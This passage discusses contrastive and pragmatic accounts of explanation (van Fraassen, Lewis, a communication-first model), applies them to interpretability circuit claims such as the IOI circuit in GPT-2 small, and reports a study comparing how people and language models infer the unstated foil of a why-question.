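In one example, a thatched house burns down during a drought. Bob knows about the thatch and the drought but not how they relate to fires. The cause of fires might be thatch only, drought only, both together, or either one. He considers these four possibilities equally likely. His own roof is also thatched. Replacing it has a reward of 0. Keeping it has a reward of 1 if the cause is drought only and −1 otherwise.

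Suppose that fires need both thatch and drought. Blaming the thatch is then as informative as blaming the drought, because each rules out one of the four arrangements. But blaming the thatch is more useful, because it rules out the only arrangement in which Bob should keep his roof.

This example works only if Bob sometimes chooses badly. Keeping the roof has an expected reward of −0.5 before he hears anything, so a perfectly rational Bob would replace it with or without an explanation. If we set the model's parameter for the listener's rationality to 1, a Bob who takes messages literally replaces his roof 62% of the time without an explanation, 73% of the time after hearing about the thatch and 58% of the time after hearing about the drought. The drought was a cause, but mentioning it would make Bob more likely to choose badly.

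If the speaker doesn't know what the listener has to decide, *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* replaces the decision with a "manipulation game". The listener picks one factor to change and wins if the change would affect whether the fact holds. Suppose 10% of houses have thatched roofs and, independently, 80% are in a drought. If fires need both, changing the roof matters for 80% of houses and changing the weather for 10%, so the speaker should mention the thatch. If either is enough, the figures are 20% and 90%, so the speaker should mention the drought. In experiments, people likewise prefer the unusual cause when an outcome needs both and the usual cause when either is enough.

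The model also shows why it can help to cite a cause the listener already knows. Bob arrives late to meet Charlie, who is cross. Bob knows his lateness is one reason, and wonders whether Charlie is also cross about a forgotten birthday. If Alice has time to give only one reason and says "because you were late", Bob can infer that the birthday didn't matter, because otherwise she would have mentioned it.

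Harding and colleagues use the model to argue that we don't need a relevance relation that varies with context. Van Fraassen had supported such a relation with Hanson's example of a death on the road, which a physician, a barrister, a carriage-builder and a planner each explain differently. Harding and colleagues reply that all four describe parts of the same causal model, and that each chooses the part their likely listeners can use. A physician who had witnessed the crash and was asked in court whether the driver was distracted would not help by describing the victim's injuries. The model also avoids Kitcher and Salmon's objection, because it requires every explanation to cite a cause. Harding and colleagues concede that a follower of van Fraassen could adopt the same restriction.

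For circuits, however, causal dependence alone can't serve as the relevance relation. The model assumes that speaker and listener already agree on a fixed set of variables. It can explain why we should say that a trained pigeon pecked at a target because the target was red, not because it was scarlet, since both words describe the value of one variable, colour. But it can't determine whether researchers should describe GPT-2 small in terms of heads, neurons or the steps of an algorithm, because each of these needs its own set of variables. Researchers still have to make that choice when they decide what kind of reason they are looking for.

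### How people fill in a missing foil

If a question doesn't state its foil, the listener has to infer it. *Explanation's Many Contrasts*, a chapter of *Explanation and determination*, suggests that "Why did Adam eat the apple?" means "Why did he eat it rather than not eat it?" if no more specific contrast is apparent.

In *Why Someone Asked 'Why'*, Besch and Gerstenberg (2026) tested how people choose between more specific foils. They wrote five short scenarios, each in three versions. In one version, Frank wants cooler air, and turning on the air conditioning would work better than opening a window. Sally opens the window, and someone asks why.

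About 50 people read all 15 versions and chose which of three possible contrasts the questioner meant. Three other groups of about 50 read the same versions and made a different judgement about the corresponding events. The researchers compared how often each group chose each option.

| What the group judged | Correlation with the chosen foils | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| What could happen next, before learning what did happen | 0.58 | 33% |
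| Which alternative was closest to what happened | 0.62 | 37% |
| What could have happened instead | 0.82 | 67% |

Once people know the outcome, they therefore seem to choose a foil mostly by what they think could have happened instead. In the version above, readers might at first expect Frank to act. After learning that Sally opened the window, they tend to think the questioner wonders why she didn't turn on the air conditioning. But the people who chose the foils weren't the ones who made the other judgements, so the experiment doesn't show that any one person reasons this way.

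Besch and Gerstenberg gave the same tasks to four language models and sampled 50 answers to each question. Llama-3.1-70B's most common foil matched people's in 12 of the 15 versions, GPT-5.2's in 10, Mistral-7B's in 6 and Qwen2.5-7B's in 5. Random guessing would match in about 5. Judgements of what could have happened instead explained 37% of the variance in GPT-5.2's foils and 31% in Llama's, but only 16% in Mistral's and 3% in Qwen's.

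A second analysis used the individual choices instead of percentages. For people, judgements about what else could have happened predicted the foils much better than treating all three options as equally likely. For the language models, no judgement did better than that. Besch and Gerstenberg conclude that the models' choices only appear to follow human reasoning. This goes beyond their evidence, because they compared answers and didn't examine how the models produced them. A model that gives nearly the same answer 50 times would also do badly in the second analysis whenever its judgement and its foil differed, because confident mistakes are heavily penalised. The models also date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones might do better. Still, Besch and Gerstenberg sensibly advise that people who ask a chatbot a why-question may need to state the foil.

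The scenarios were about everyday actions, where readers know what people might have done instead. Readers of a circuit paper may know less about what the model might have predicted instead. "John" is an obvious alternative to "Mary" after "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to". But readers who apply the default from *Explanation's Many Contrasts* will ask why the model predicts "Mary" rather than anything else, which the IOI circuit doesn't explain.

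### A title that names no contrast

The title of Wang and colleagues' paper mentions "a Circuit for Indirect Object Identification in GPT-2 small" but not the logit difference or the comparison sentences, which the paper itself specifies.

For van Fraassen, the claim "these 26 heads explain indirect object identification in GPT-2 small" is incomplete. Until we know the foil and the comparison, we have no definite question, so we can't say whether the heads favour the topic.

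For Lewis, the claim can be true as it stands. His main thesis covers single events, but he extends it to kinds of events by describing what their causal histories have in common, and he allows for exceptions. The 26 heads are a shared part of the causal histories of many outputs. But readers might infer too much from the claim. They might think that the heads explain why GPT-2 small outputs a name at all, or that the MLP layers don't matter, just as Bob infers that the birthday didn't matter. Bob's inference is safe because Alice knows all the causes and would have mentioned the birthday if it had mattered, but Wang and colleagues left the MLP layers out because they chose to study attention heads.

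Van Fraassen and Lewis would therefore both have reason to add "rather than the subject's name, compared with sentences that have three unrelated names" to the claim. Van Fraassen needs it to turn the claim into an answer we can judge. Lewis would use it to warn readers that the researchers have left out causes that the two cases share.

Van Fraassen and Lewis still disagree about whether to combine circuits from different comparisons. In the toy network, the circuit is C alone if the counterfactual repeats "Mary", and B and C if it uses three new names. Van Fraassen would keep these circuits apart as answers to different questions, as he did with the explanations of the road death. Lewis could combine them, because B and C both belong to the causal history of the preference. He could also add A as a cause of the high logit for "Mary".

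Lewis's approach suits a network, because researchers can rerun the network under each comparison and collect the results. But they can't combine effect sizes this way. Restoring C raises the logit difference by 4 with one counterfactual and by 2 with the other, and neither number is the effect of C in general. So researchers can list causes without stating a contrast, but they have to state one when they report the size of an effect. This favours van Fraassen for most circuit claims, since researchers usually decide which components belong to a circuit by measuring effects.

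### What "pragmatic" means

Philosophers and AI researchers use "pragmatic" for several easily confused ideas. Van Fraassen calls explanation pragmatic because it depends on context, which determines the question someone is asking. An answer to that question can be false even if people find it helpful.

Rune Nyrup and Diana Robinson's "explanatory pragmatism" (2022), which they illustrate with medical AI, is closer to Harding and colleagues' model. They treat explaining as helping a particular audience understand something for a particular purpose. The same account of an AI model could therefore be a good explanation for its developers and a poor one for doctors.

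Páez (2019), in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, also focuses on what users such as doctors and parole officers understand. He distances himself from van Fraassen, whose theory he thinks lacks "any sort of objectivity". But like van Fraassen, who held that false theories can explain, Páez allows that people can understand a system through a simplified model that is literally false. He thinks we need such models because we can't trace a deep network's mistakes to particular causal paths in its hidden layers. Circuit research has since weakened that argument. For example, Hanna and colleagues' Greater-Than circuit helps explain why GPT-2 small predicts years that are too late when a sentence gives the end year first.

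Neel Nanda and colleagues (2025) use "pragmatic" for the research strategy of judging interpretability by its measurable usefulness. A method that reliably caught a model's errors would do well by this standard even if nobody understood how the model made them. Páez would not count that as success, because the users would still not understand the model. A simplified account of GPT-2 small might help people understand it without improving any measurable result, and Nanda and colleagues would have little reason to value it.
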